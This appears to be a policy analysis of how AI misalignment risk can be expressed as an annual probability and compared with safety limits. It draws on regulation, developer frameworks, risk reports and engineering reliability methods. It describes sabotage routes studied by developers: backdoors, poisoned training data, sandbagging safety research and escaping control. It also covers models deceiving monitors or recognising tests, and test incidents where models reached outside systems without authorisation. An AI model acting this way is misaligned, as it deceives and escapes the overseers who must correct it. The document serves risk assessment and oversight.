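Marginal figures are also hard to add up into an annual total. For example, two models might be equally useful to hackers, so that either one alone would raise the number of successful attacks from one a year to three and the second would add nothing. Each developer could then truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, given the other's model. An insurer or regulator who added up these reports would get zero, even though the two models together account for two extra attacks a year.

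Misaligned models do not substitute for each other in this way, because each could cause a disaster of its own. Only total risk is therefore a safe basis for a misalignment limit. Without AI, misaligned models would cause no disasters, so the hypothetical model's marginal risk over a world without AI is the full 0.1%. If its developer instead compared it with a predecessor that had the same 0.1% risk and was about to be retired, its marginal risk would be zero and it would meet the limit.

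Some developers have included marginal-risk clauses in their policies. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model without them, because the extra risk attributable to Anthropic would then be small. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause. Koessler and colleagues had warned that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

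### What European and Californian law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models could pose "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by signing the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Its safety chapter applies to models, not the products built on them, so its unit is the single model. A signatory must define in advance what level of each systemic risk it will accept, and may release a model only if all of these risks are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, but the developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

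The Code therefore sets neither a likelihood nor a period. It requires a safety margin and lets a developer express an estimated risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. The estimate can be "moderate", or a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, gives 12 months as the longest interval between assessments, but a developer can review its framework every year without stating a risk per year.

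California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a severity threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The invented event, with 1,000 deaths and $100 billion in losses, is far above this threshold if the model acts in one of those ways. The law does not specify whether a chance of 0.1% is "material" or set a period over which to measure that chance.

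Both regimes cover misalignment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, notes that SB 53 and the EU Code each address loss of control, as does a bill by the US senators Hawley and Blumenthal. The paper sorts loss of control into three degrees by how severe and how lasting it is. It also plots 12 scenarios from the literature by those two qualities, on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100, but does not plot their likelihood.

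SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The framework is therefore the place to look for a numerical risk limit. However, the fines may discourage developers from including one, since it is easier to prove that a developer broke a precise limit than a vague one.

### What developers have committed to

In December 2025, SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria covering how each company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. On each criterion, a framework scored 0% if it did not mention the subject, 10% if it merely acknowledged it, and at most 100%. Two researchers split the initial scoring and two others checked it. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere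 to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

Meta scored highest of the 12 companies for defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. One criterion was whether the company expressed its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and no company scored above 10% on it. Meta received 10% for hoping that its work would encourage research on quantifying risk. OpenAI received the same score for giving rough numbers for severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars), but it did not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

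The severities alone vary widely. The invented event would fall at or just below the bottom of OpenAI's range. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and the same event would cause ten times as many deaths and a hundred times as much damage.

Misalignment received even less attention. Google DeepMind described its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and said it attached no acceptance criteria to them. xAI did not state a tolerance for losing control of a model, but it set a target of a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure to lie. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists this target as a threshold for loss of control. The rate is a share of test questions, and nobody has shown how to convert it into an annual probability of disaster.

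SaferAI took its scoring criteria from the framework of Campos and colleagues, so the scores measure how far companies were from SaferAI's own ideal. It had also helped G42, one of the 12 companies, to write its framework. The assessors looked only at published commitments, which a company might exceed in private or fail to keep. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment period. These limitations have little effect on the finding about quantitative tolerance, because checking whether a framework contains a probability of harm requires less judgement than the other scores do.

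### Proposals made in 2026

Later proposals have been more specific about harm than about likelihood. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even if they were not at fault. Its threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, "per event or over any 12-month period". The 12-month period allows smaller harms to be added together, so a model linked to ten deaths a month would reach the threshold within a year even if no single event came near it. Because liability follows harm that has already happened, the bill does not need to specify a likelihood, and it would affect an assessor's calculation mainly by changing who pays.

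Other groups prefer red lines, which are outright prohibitions. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries, who discussed which risks nobody should permit and how to enforce a ban. A red line works well for something a developer does, such as connecting a model to nuclear weapons, but less well for an outcome. No developer can show that the chance of a misaligned model causing a disaster is exactly zero, so a ban on that outcome still needs a threshold below which the chance is treated as zero.

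Jackson and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the Berkeley recommendations, argue that thresholds should be quantitative so that people can tell when they are approaching one. They propose Bayesian networks, which link the steps leading to a harm and update the probability of each as evidence arrives. But they apply the method to phishing, which has a record of past attacks, and even there they offer no single limit.

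*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example safety case that allows a risk of 1 in 40,000 for scheming. No regulator has adopted this figure as a limit. The invented model's 1 in 1,000 is 40 times as large, though a fair comparison would require both figures to cover the same harm and period.

Some advocates of safety cases want developers to argue that the probability of catastrophe stays below an acceptable level during a "deployment window". This is the per-deployment probability, and it suits a model whose disposition was already fixed by training. Ziosi and colleagues describe the idea in their 2026 review, but they doubt that safety cases can handle risks that are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model.

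The review lists the unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, without proposing answers. Two of them are directly relevant to units. First, companies judge each kind of risk separately, and seldom say how the risks combine or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. A developer could therefore meet separate limits for cyberattacks, weapons and misalignment while the total risk exceeded what a regulator would accept from one product. Second, there are no relevant historical data on loss of control, so any number for it has to come mainly from expert judgement.

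### The case against numerical limits

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that current estimates of AI risk are poor. Besides the lack of data, Koessler and colleagues point out that nobody understands well why models fail, and that companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might attack and which defences are weak. They therefore propose that risk limits inform decisions without determining them. Campos and colleagues make a stronger argument, that a developer without a stated risk tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies that it accepts some level of risk. Leaving out the number keeps outsiders from knowing that level, and conceals the uncertainty without reducing it. This supports writing the number down, but it does not make a 1% credence in misalignment reliable enough to decide whether to release a model.

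A number can also look more exact than it is. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score may compress uncertainty and mislead anyone using it to compare unlike risks or divide a budget. Raman and colleagues add that an assessor who relies only on probabilities may neglect dangers that nobody can assign a probability to. Ranges, which the EU Code permits, partly answer these objections. Words such as "moderate" avoid false precision but are too vague to check. Two assessors may both call a risk "low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000, and the invented model would be tolerable only at the lower probability.

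Some critics object that a general-purpose model is like electricity, with too many uses for its maker to foresee or answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law often has to decide which consequences a person is responsible for, and that a regulator could do the same by listing the effects that count. They think a limit on developers is most justified when a single event causes great harm and no other company could be held to account. Misalignment fits that description better than most misuse, because the fault is in the model.

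The dispute over values is harder to answer. Someone has to decide how much a life is worth, how much future generations count and how cautious to be when the facts are unclear. Regulators in established industries disagree too. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found acceptable frequencies ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these choices whenever they release a model, and that regulators have a better claim to make them. In the four industries that CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* examines (nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation), government agencies commonly make them. Most participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) wanted several groups involved in the decision, rather than companies or governments alone. A limit chosen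 this way would still be a compromise, as the nuclear limits are, but the public could see it and argue about it.

Another concern is that any numerical limit, whatever its unit, gives developers a reason to report low estimates of risk.

Of the main proposals and rules in the table, only the example from Campos and colleagues gives a likelihood of harm over a set period, and it concerns damage to infrastructure by people using AI.

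| Proposal or rule | What it limits or counts | Likelihood | Period | Applies to | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Likelihood and severity of harm, mainly to set capability thresholds | Left open | 12 months suggested | A company's decision about one system | Covered, as total risk |
| Campos and colleagues | Probability times severity, or the chance of a described scenario | 10% in an example | One year in the example | AI systems in aggregate, though the example is ambiguous | Covered in principle, without a number |
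| Raman and colleagues | Mostly dangerous abilities | Left blank | None | One model | Covered, as autonomy and deception |
| Frontier Model Forum | Dangerous abilities, until risk estimates improve | None | None | One model or system | Not singled out |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk levels that the developer defines, based on capabilities | Optional | None; review at least every 12 months | One model | Covered, as loss of control |
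| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | None; a single incident | Developers of frontier models | Covered, as evading control or unsupervised crime |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in damage or major disruption | None | One event or any 12 months | Developers of frontier models | Covered if it causes the harm |
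| xAI's honesty target | Share of dishonest answers on a test | Below 1 in 2 answers | None | One model | Covered only indirectly |

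## Stating the misalignment probability so that it can be converted

To compare a model's risk with a limit, an assessor also needs a probability for the model. This has to come from the developer or an outside evaluator, who may say only that "the risk from misalignment is low". The assessor can't convert that statement into an annual frequency because it gives no number or time period, and "risk" could mean the chance that the model has bad aims or the chance that people die.

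Official definitions of risk differ too. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, the general standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a delayed product launch could count. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A safety regulator needs the Guide 51 definition.

### A vague statement rewritten

For the invented model, the developer could replace "the risk is low" with this:

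> Version 1.0 of the model will be in service for two years from 1 January 2027, including use inside the company, and will run only on the developer's servers. The developer puts the probability that the model has a misaligned disposition at 1%. If it has one, there is a 10% chance that it will cause an event during those two years that kills 1,000 people and costs $100 billion. Five assessors set both figures by judgement on 1 December 2026, after the tests listed in the safety case. For the 10%, they assumed that the monitoring in the safety case operates throughout and that every month is equally dangerous.

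The version number matters because retraining can change the model's disposition. The period includes internal use because a model can do harm before its developer releases it, or even if the developer never does. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic included in its risk assessment even though it intended to keep the model internal.

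The statement gives both deaths and costs because the regulator's limit applies to deaths and the insurer pays for losses. If the model could also cause smaller or larger disasters, each size would need its own probability to go on the F-N curve.

Stating which safeguards and evidence the figures already reflect keeps people from counting them twice. Suppose that monitoring stops half of the disasters a misaligned model would otherwise cause, and that the 10% already allows for this. A regulator who didn't know that might halve the figure again, to 5%. The regulator might also lower the 1% because the model passed its tests, without knowing that the assessors had already done so.

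### Which kind of misalignment

A 1% credence that a model is misaligned means little until the developer defines "misaligned", because the probability can be high under one definition and very low under another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates misalignment the company knows about from severe misalignment it may have missed. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post explaining the report's method, Anthropic rates the probability of known misalignment as high because it has already seen examples, though it does not consider them catastrophic. It rates severe, undetected misalignment across a wide range of situations as "very unlikely".

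Either a broad or a narrow definition of misalignment will work if both probabilities use the same one. Suppose the developer of the invented model counted any lasting tendency to cheat on difficult tasks. Its credence in misalignment might then be 50%, but a model with that tendency might have only a 0.2% chance of causing the event, so the product would still be 0.1%. Multiplying the 50% by the original 10% would give 5%, which is fifty times too high, and multiplying the original 1% by the 0.2% would give 0.002%, which is fifty times too low.

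The chance of harm also has to describe a model that is misaligned despite having passed its tests. Such a model is probably better than most at hiding what it does, so monitors are less likely to stop it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can deceive its monitors. If it can, the credence in misalignment is 5% and a misaligned model has a 50% chance of causing the event. If it cannot, the figures are 0.5% and 5%. Averaging each figure across the two cases gives 0.95% and 9.5%, which multiply to 0.09%. But multiplying the figures within each case and then averaging gives 0.27%, three times as much. The 10% chance of harm in the invented example is meant to allow for this already, but a real assessor would have to check that their own figure does.

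Anthropic's August assessment is vulnerable to the same problem. According to the forum post, many of its claims depend on the assumption that models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If that assumption is wrong, undetected misalignment is more likely and the safeguards are less likely to work.

### Anthropic's ratings and METR's reviews

Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk from its models in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from models deployed by summer 2025 was "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and in April it rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low",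 citing recent cybersecurity incidents, but acknowledged that the evidence could still support "very low".

These ratings rank the risks but do not measure them. A reader can tell that Anthropic thought the risk had risen by August, but not whether it had doubled or grown a hundredfold. Anthropic could fix much of this by publishing the probability range that each rating represents. If "low" meant between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each model in service, for example, an assessor could at least convert the two ends of the range to annual risks.

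The ratings also lack a time period. The August report covers models as of 15 July 2026, chiefly Mythos 5 and Model 2, but that date does not show how long they would be in use. In its June 2026 progress report, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, favours assessing a whole company at regular intervals over assessing a single model at release (METR, 2026). The period would then be the time between assessments, and the probability would cover every model the company ran during it.

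Anthropic does describe the harm, but only as actions that could later lead to deaths. The February report on Opus 4.6 concerns actions that could "significantly raise the risk of future catastrophic outcomes", such as inserting security flaws into important code. The August report considers eight routes to harm, from holding back effort on safety research to escaping the company's control. To convert either rating, an assessor would also need the probability that the sabotage eventually leads to a disaster of a stated size. That disaster could happen after the model has left service. Two of the eight routes involve helping future misaligned models, by hiding backdoors in code or by poisoning their training data. For those, the statement has to give both the model's period of service and a longer period in which the harm could occur.

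The threat rated in the February report includes "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations as well as the pursuit of dangerous goals. The rating therefore covers more than a misaligned disposition, so an assessor could not use it as the 1% probability of misalignment.

The August report's formal model comes closer to a convertible statement. It treats the risk as expected harm and breaks it into, in effect, how likely each kind of misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how likely the safeguards are to fail. For severe misalignment that is undetected and widespread, the forum post lists the likelihood as "very low" and the failure of safeguards as "somewhat low", and it lists no rating for the amount of harm. An assessor cannot multiply verbal ratings, especially with one missing. But the structure is sound, and numbers for all three factors would supply much of what the conversion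 needs.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR reports that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the review's conclusions did not change. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

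They agreed with "low" mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. In the invented example, this reasoning would support the 10% but not the 1%, and its support would weaken as soon as the developer trained a more capable model.

Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR based its confidence partly on weeks of deployment without a major incident, which is weak evidence that a model isn't waiting for an opportunity.

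In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR also accepted a rating of "low" for the risk from AI that speeds up AI research, though it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without numbers, nobody can tell whether this risk is as large as the misalignment risk, also rated "low", or what the two add up to.

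### Forecasts for the whole world

Public forecasters are often more willing to give a number and a date. The warnings of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became easier to convert over the autumn of 2026. In September, when he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, he wrote of "a meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Silicon Valley Escalates Warnings About Existential Risks of AI*). In November he gave a period, opening a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant that AI systems with goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die,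 but an assessor could not place so vague a death toll on an F-N curve.

A week later he told a podcast, speaking as a private citizen, that the risk of a takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026) quotes the remark in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, a headline that makes it sound more exact. On a logarithmic scale, any risk above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1%.

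People also drop conditions and periods when they repeat an estimate. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives Christiano's three-year estimate as near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the message as a 50% chance of disaster if "we press ahead as fast as we can", without giving a period. A constant risk of 10% a year would reach only 27% after three years, so either Christiano expects the danger to grow or the two estimates assume different precautions. An assessor would have to find out which before using them together.

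*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) adds that Hubinger considered current models low-risk. The two views are consistent because most of the models that will exist during the decade have yet to be trained.

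Christiano and Hubinger give cumulative probabilities for the world, meaning the chance that the event happens by the horizon, whichever models cause it. To assign part of that chance to one model, an assessor has to decide how many models could cause the event, when they will be in service and how the danger divides among them. A forecast of 10% over a decade is equally consistent with 200 models that contribute equally and independently, each with a risk of about 0.05%, and with 20 such models, each with a risk of about 0.5%. It is also just as consistent with the whole danger coming from one superintelligent model in 2033, in which case that model has a risk of 10% and every model now in service has none.

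Independence is doubtful as well. In its own argument, Anthropic assumes that its successive models behave similarly because it trains them in similar ways. If so, a flaw in the training method could give several of them the same disposition.

The events differ too. An extinction forecast gives a lower bound on the chance that AI kills at least 1,000 people, since extinction would include that, but no upper bound. The forecast may also count extinction caused by people deliberately using AI to kill, which a misalignment limit would exclude.

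| Subject of the statement | Harmful event | Likelihood | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Actions that raise the risk of a later catastrophe | "Very low but not negligible" | None |
| Mythos 5 and Model 2, August 2026 | Tampering that raises the risk of later serious harm | "Low" | None |
| The world, in Christiano's lecture | AI takeover | "High" | 3 years |
| The world, in Christiano's podcast interview | AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% | 1 year |
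| The world, in Hubinger's estimate | Human extinction | Above 10% | 10 years |
| The invented model | 1,000 deaths and a $100 billion loss | 1% credence, then a 10% chance of harm | 2 years |

### Mistaking one probability for another

A journalist who described the invented model as having "a 1% chance of causing a disaster" would overstate its risk tenfold, because a misaligned model causes the event in only one case out of ten. If the developer reports the 0.1% under the heading "misalignment risk", a regulator may easily mistake it for the credence that the model is misaligned and multiply by 10% again, which understates the risk tenfold, as one in 10,000.

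Forecasts of what AI will be able to do cause similar confusion. The podcast interview page *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) gives Christiano's view that there is a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. That is the probability that such a system exists, which is separate from the probability that it would use that power.

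Rates of bad behaviour in tests look the most like frequencies because they come from counting. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. It later found a fourth and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which turned up no others of similar severity and so lowered the rate to about one in 120 million.

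The apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,500, although no model had become safer. Most of the added transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so they belong in the denominator only when measuring how often incidents occur across all of Anthropic's records. The four cases were also not independent, since they all came from tests built by the same outside partner. They involved more than one model, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to released versions.

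Even a well-chosen rate would not be the probability that a model is misaligned. If a model deceives its testers in 5% of conversations, it may be nearly certain that every copy has a deceptive disposition, which shows in one conversation out of twenty. The 5% is also not the chance of a disaster, since most deceptive answers cause no deaths. A model that never deceived its testers might still be misaligned and good at recognising tests.

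Test results belong with the evidence for the credence. They change it in the same way that time in service without a disaster does. If a sound model always passes a test and a misaligned model passes it 80% of the time, a pass lowers the credence from 1% to about 0.8%.

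## Converting the probability into an annual figure

The developer's statement about the invented model gives a 1% credence that the model is misaligned, a 10% chance that a misaligned model causes the event, and two years of service. An assessor can get an annual figure by multiplying the two probabilities and dividing by two years. This figure is an average, so the risk in one of the years could be much higher. It also leaves out the developer's other models.

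### Dividing by the length of service

The per-deployment probability is 1% × 10%, or 0.1%. Dividing this by two years of service gives 0.05% per year, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. The British criteria set a limit of 10⁻⁵ per year for an event that kills 1,000 people, so the model's annual risk is 50 times that limit.

Engineers make the same division. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists an American bridge standard with a lifetime failure target of about 2.3 in 10,000 and gives its annual equivalent as about 3 in a million. The annual figure is the lifetime target divided by a typical service life of 75 years.

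Dividing works only when the probability is small. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a period of rapid AI progress using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario has a 75% chance over 18 months that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Dividing gives 4.2% a month, but a constant hazard of 4.2% a month would reach only 53% after 18 months, because the catastrophe can happen only once and each month's risk applies only if it has not happened yet. The hazard rate that does produce 75% is

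−ln(1 − 0.75) / 18 = 0.077 per month

or nearly twice the simple quotient. For the invented model, the same formula gives 5.0025 × 10⁻⁴ per year instead of 5 × 10⁻⁴, a difference that nobody needs to worry about.

An assessor can also work backwards from the limit. A limit of 10⁻⁵ per year allows a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ over two years. If a misaligned model still has a 10% chance of causing the event, the credence in misalignment can be at most 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. If the credence stays at 1%, the chance that a misaligned model causes the event has to fall from 10% to 0.2%.

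Tests alone are unlikely to bring the credence down that far. If a misaligned model passes each test 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, reaching 0.02% would take 18 passes, and each test would have to catch misaligned models that the others miss. A model that can recognise one test may well recognise all 18, in which case the last 17 passes add no evidence.

Another weakness of the simple average is that a developer can lower it by announcing a longer service life. Suppose that a misaligned model would either cause the event in its first few months or never cause it. The per-deployment probability is then 0.1% however long the model stays in service, yet a developer that announced a service life of 100 years would meet the limit exactly. Assessors should reject such averaging, as nuclear inspectors do.

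### How the hazard changes over time

To find out when the risk falls, the assessor needs the hazard rate at each moment. Let *p* be the credence that the model is misaligned. (In the formula for aircraft software, *p* was the credence that the code was sound.) Suppose a misaligned model causes the event at a constant rate of *r* per year and a sound model never causes it.

At release, the chance that the model will get through *t* years without the event has the same form as in the aircraft formula:

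1 − *p* + *p* exp(−*rt*)

The chance that the event happens in a short slice of time around *t* is *p r* exp(−*rt*) multiplied by the length of the slice. *Time-Variant System Reliability with Infinite Delay Based on Girsanov's Transformation* (2022) gives the standard definition of the hazard rate, which is the probability density of failure at time *t* divided by the chance of surviving until then. For a hidden disposition this is

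h(*t*) = *p r* exp(−*rt*) / (1 − *p* + *p* exp(−*rt*))

In the formula, the hazard is *r* multiplied by the credence that the model is misaligned, given *t* years without the event. It starts at *p* × *r* and falls, although the model itself is not getting any safer. Each month without the event is slightly more likely with a sound model than with a misaligned one, so the assessor's credence in misalignment drops. With a storage tank, by contrast, the analyst already knows the failure rate, so a year without a failure doesn't change the estimate.

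For the invented model, a 10% chance over two years means 1 − exp(−2*r*) = 0.1, so *r* is about 0.053 per year. The hazard falls from 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ per year at release to 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ after two years. The chance of the event is 0.051% in the first year and 0.049% in the second, so the average of 0.05% is close to both.

The average is much less useful if a misaligned model acts quickly. With *r* = 2, a misaligned model would cause the event after six months on average and would be 98% likely to cause it within two years. The risk is then 0.86% in the first year and 0.12% in the second. The average of 0.49% is just over half the first year's risk and about four times the second's.

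That model is more dangerous overall than the one in the example, but timing matters even when the total risk is the same. Suppose only one misaligned model in ten would ever cause the event, and those models act at *r* = 2. The per-deployment probability is again about 0.1% and the annual average again about 0.05%, but the risk is 0.086% in the first year, which is 86 times the limit, and 0.012% in the second.

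Real systems can be more extreme than this. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose original control system was certain to destroy it. One flight revealed the fault, and averaging the risk over a planned series of launches would have made no sense.

The derivation assumes that a sound model never causes the event, which is too generous, since a well-meaning model can still make a terrible mistake. This hardly matters while the credence in misalignment is as high as 1%. The same three researchers explain why in a later paper, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. Suppose that an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and thinks that it could fail once in 1,000 uses if that claim is wrong.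 The bound on the chance of failure at the next use is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The result is 10,000 times worse than the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Improving the claim to one failure in a trillion uses would barely change the result. Similarly, making aligned models even less prone to mistakes would not noticeably lower the 5 × 10⁻⁴. To lower it, a developer would have to reduce the doubt or limit what a misaligned model could do.

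### The same problem in bridge design

Structural engineers also have to reconcile annual and lifetime figures, and their usual conversion goes wrong for the same reason. *BS EN 1990* (2005), the British edition of the Eurocode on the basis of structural design, sets targets using a reliability index, which rises as the probability of failure falls. For ordinary structures such as homes and offices, the target is 4.7 over one year and 3.8 over 50 years, corresponding to failure probabilities of about 1.3 in a million and 72 in a million.

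The two targets roughly agree if every year is a fresh draw. The chance of failure over 50 years is then

1 − (1 − 0.0000013)⁵⁰

which is 65 in a million. The standard attaches a condition to this conversion: the main uncertainty has to come from loads, such as wind or traffic, whose yearly maxima are statistically independent.

de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars (2023), in *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts*, point out that this is unrealistic for a bridge's strength and its own weight. Nobody knows either exactly, but both are settled when the builders finish, and the same bridge faces the traffic every year. If the concrete is weaker than the designers thought, it is weaker in all 50 years.

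To measure the effect, de Vries and colleagues modelled a bridge with a 50-metre span that exactly met the 50-year target, and calculated its chance of failing in each year, given that it had survived until then. In their concrete version, the bridge's own weight made up 70% of the load. The risk was highest in the first year, when the reliability index was 4.3, below the annual target of 4.7. An index of 4.3 means a failure probability of about 8.5 in a million, six times the 50-year average. A bridge that is too weak tends to fail early, so one that has stood for decades is probably strong. In the steel version, traffic made up 70% of the load, and peak traffic loads varied independently from year to year. The lowest index was 4.6, much closer to the target.

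An AI model with a hidden disposition resembles the concrete bridge because the largest uncertainty in both cases is about something settled before service began. But a model's opportunities to do harm may grow, and then a better comparison is a steel bridge that accumulates fatigue damage from passing lorries. De Vries and colleagues modelled such a bridge and found that the danger rose with age. If use of the invented model doubled in its second year, and the danger from a misaligned model doubled with it, the risk would be 0.051% in the first year and 0.095% in the second.

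Since a bridge's worst year can come at either end of its life, de Vries and colleagues recommend judging it by its lowest annual reliability. A lifetime figure would let several very safe years make up for an unacceptably dangerous one. This seems right for AI as well, for the same reason.

Even the loads may not be as independent as the standard assumes. *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods* (2012) notes that yearly maximum loads share common influences, including errors in the engineer's model of them. Similarly, an assessor who underestimates *r* for an AI model underestimates it for every year of service, so spreading the risk over more years will not average out the error.

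The Eurocode treats its failure probabilities as notional values for comparing designs, and warns that they leave out human error and may not match how often structures actually fail. HSE's framework, however, is based on industrial data, so an assessor who compares 5 × 10⁻⁴ with 10⁻⁵ is claiming to have estimated a real frequency, which is a stronger claim than a bridge designer has to make.

### What a quiet year shows

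If the model has been in service for *t* years without the event, the credence that it is misaligned becomes

*p* exp(−*rt*) / (1 − *p* + *p* exp(−*rt*))

With *r* = 0.053, one quiet year lowers the credence from 1% to 0.95%. With *r* = 2, it lowers it to 0.14%, because a misaligned model would probably have caused the event by then. A quiet year is therefore strong evidence against misalignment only when *r* is high. If the event happens, the formula no longer applies, and the credence rises to 100%, assuming sound models never cause the event.

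Nobody knows *r*, so Bishop and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, ask for only one prior belief, the probability that a system has no dangerous fault. They then assume the failure rate that makes the future look worst, given the clean record so far. This rate lies between very high rates, at which the system would have failed already, and very low rates, at which future failure is unlikely. It falls as the record lengthens.

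For the invented model after one quiet year, this method gives a worst-case *r* of about 0.69 per year and a second-year risk of 0.25%, which is five times the figure for the steady case and 250 times the limit. The model would need a clean record of about 370 years for its worst-case risk over the next year to fall to the limit of 10⁻⁵. Experience in service can support many useful safety claims, but it cannot by itself bring a model with a 1% credence of misalignment within a limit of this kind.

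An assessor can't use one pessimistic value of *r* throughout. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that an assumption is conservative only relative to a particular claim and a particular record. For the invented model's first year, the most pessimistic assumption is that a misaligned model acts at once, which puts the whole 1% in that year. For the second year, the same assumption would be far too optimistic, because under that assumption a first year without incident would prove that the model was sound.

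Bishop and colleagues developed their method for self-driving vehicles, where each accident-free period justifies a larger fleet. In one of their examples, an operator who starts out 92% sure that its vehicles have no dangerous fault can be 95% confident of avoiding accidents for five times as much driving as it has already done. With a fixed fleet, one accident-free year therefore supports that confidence for the next five years. If the fleet has been growing at a steady rate and continues to do so, it will do that much driving in only about a year and a half. AI developers face the same problem when a model becomes popular, because a first year without incidents among few users supports the same confidence for only a short period with many users.

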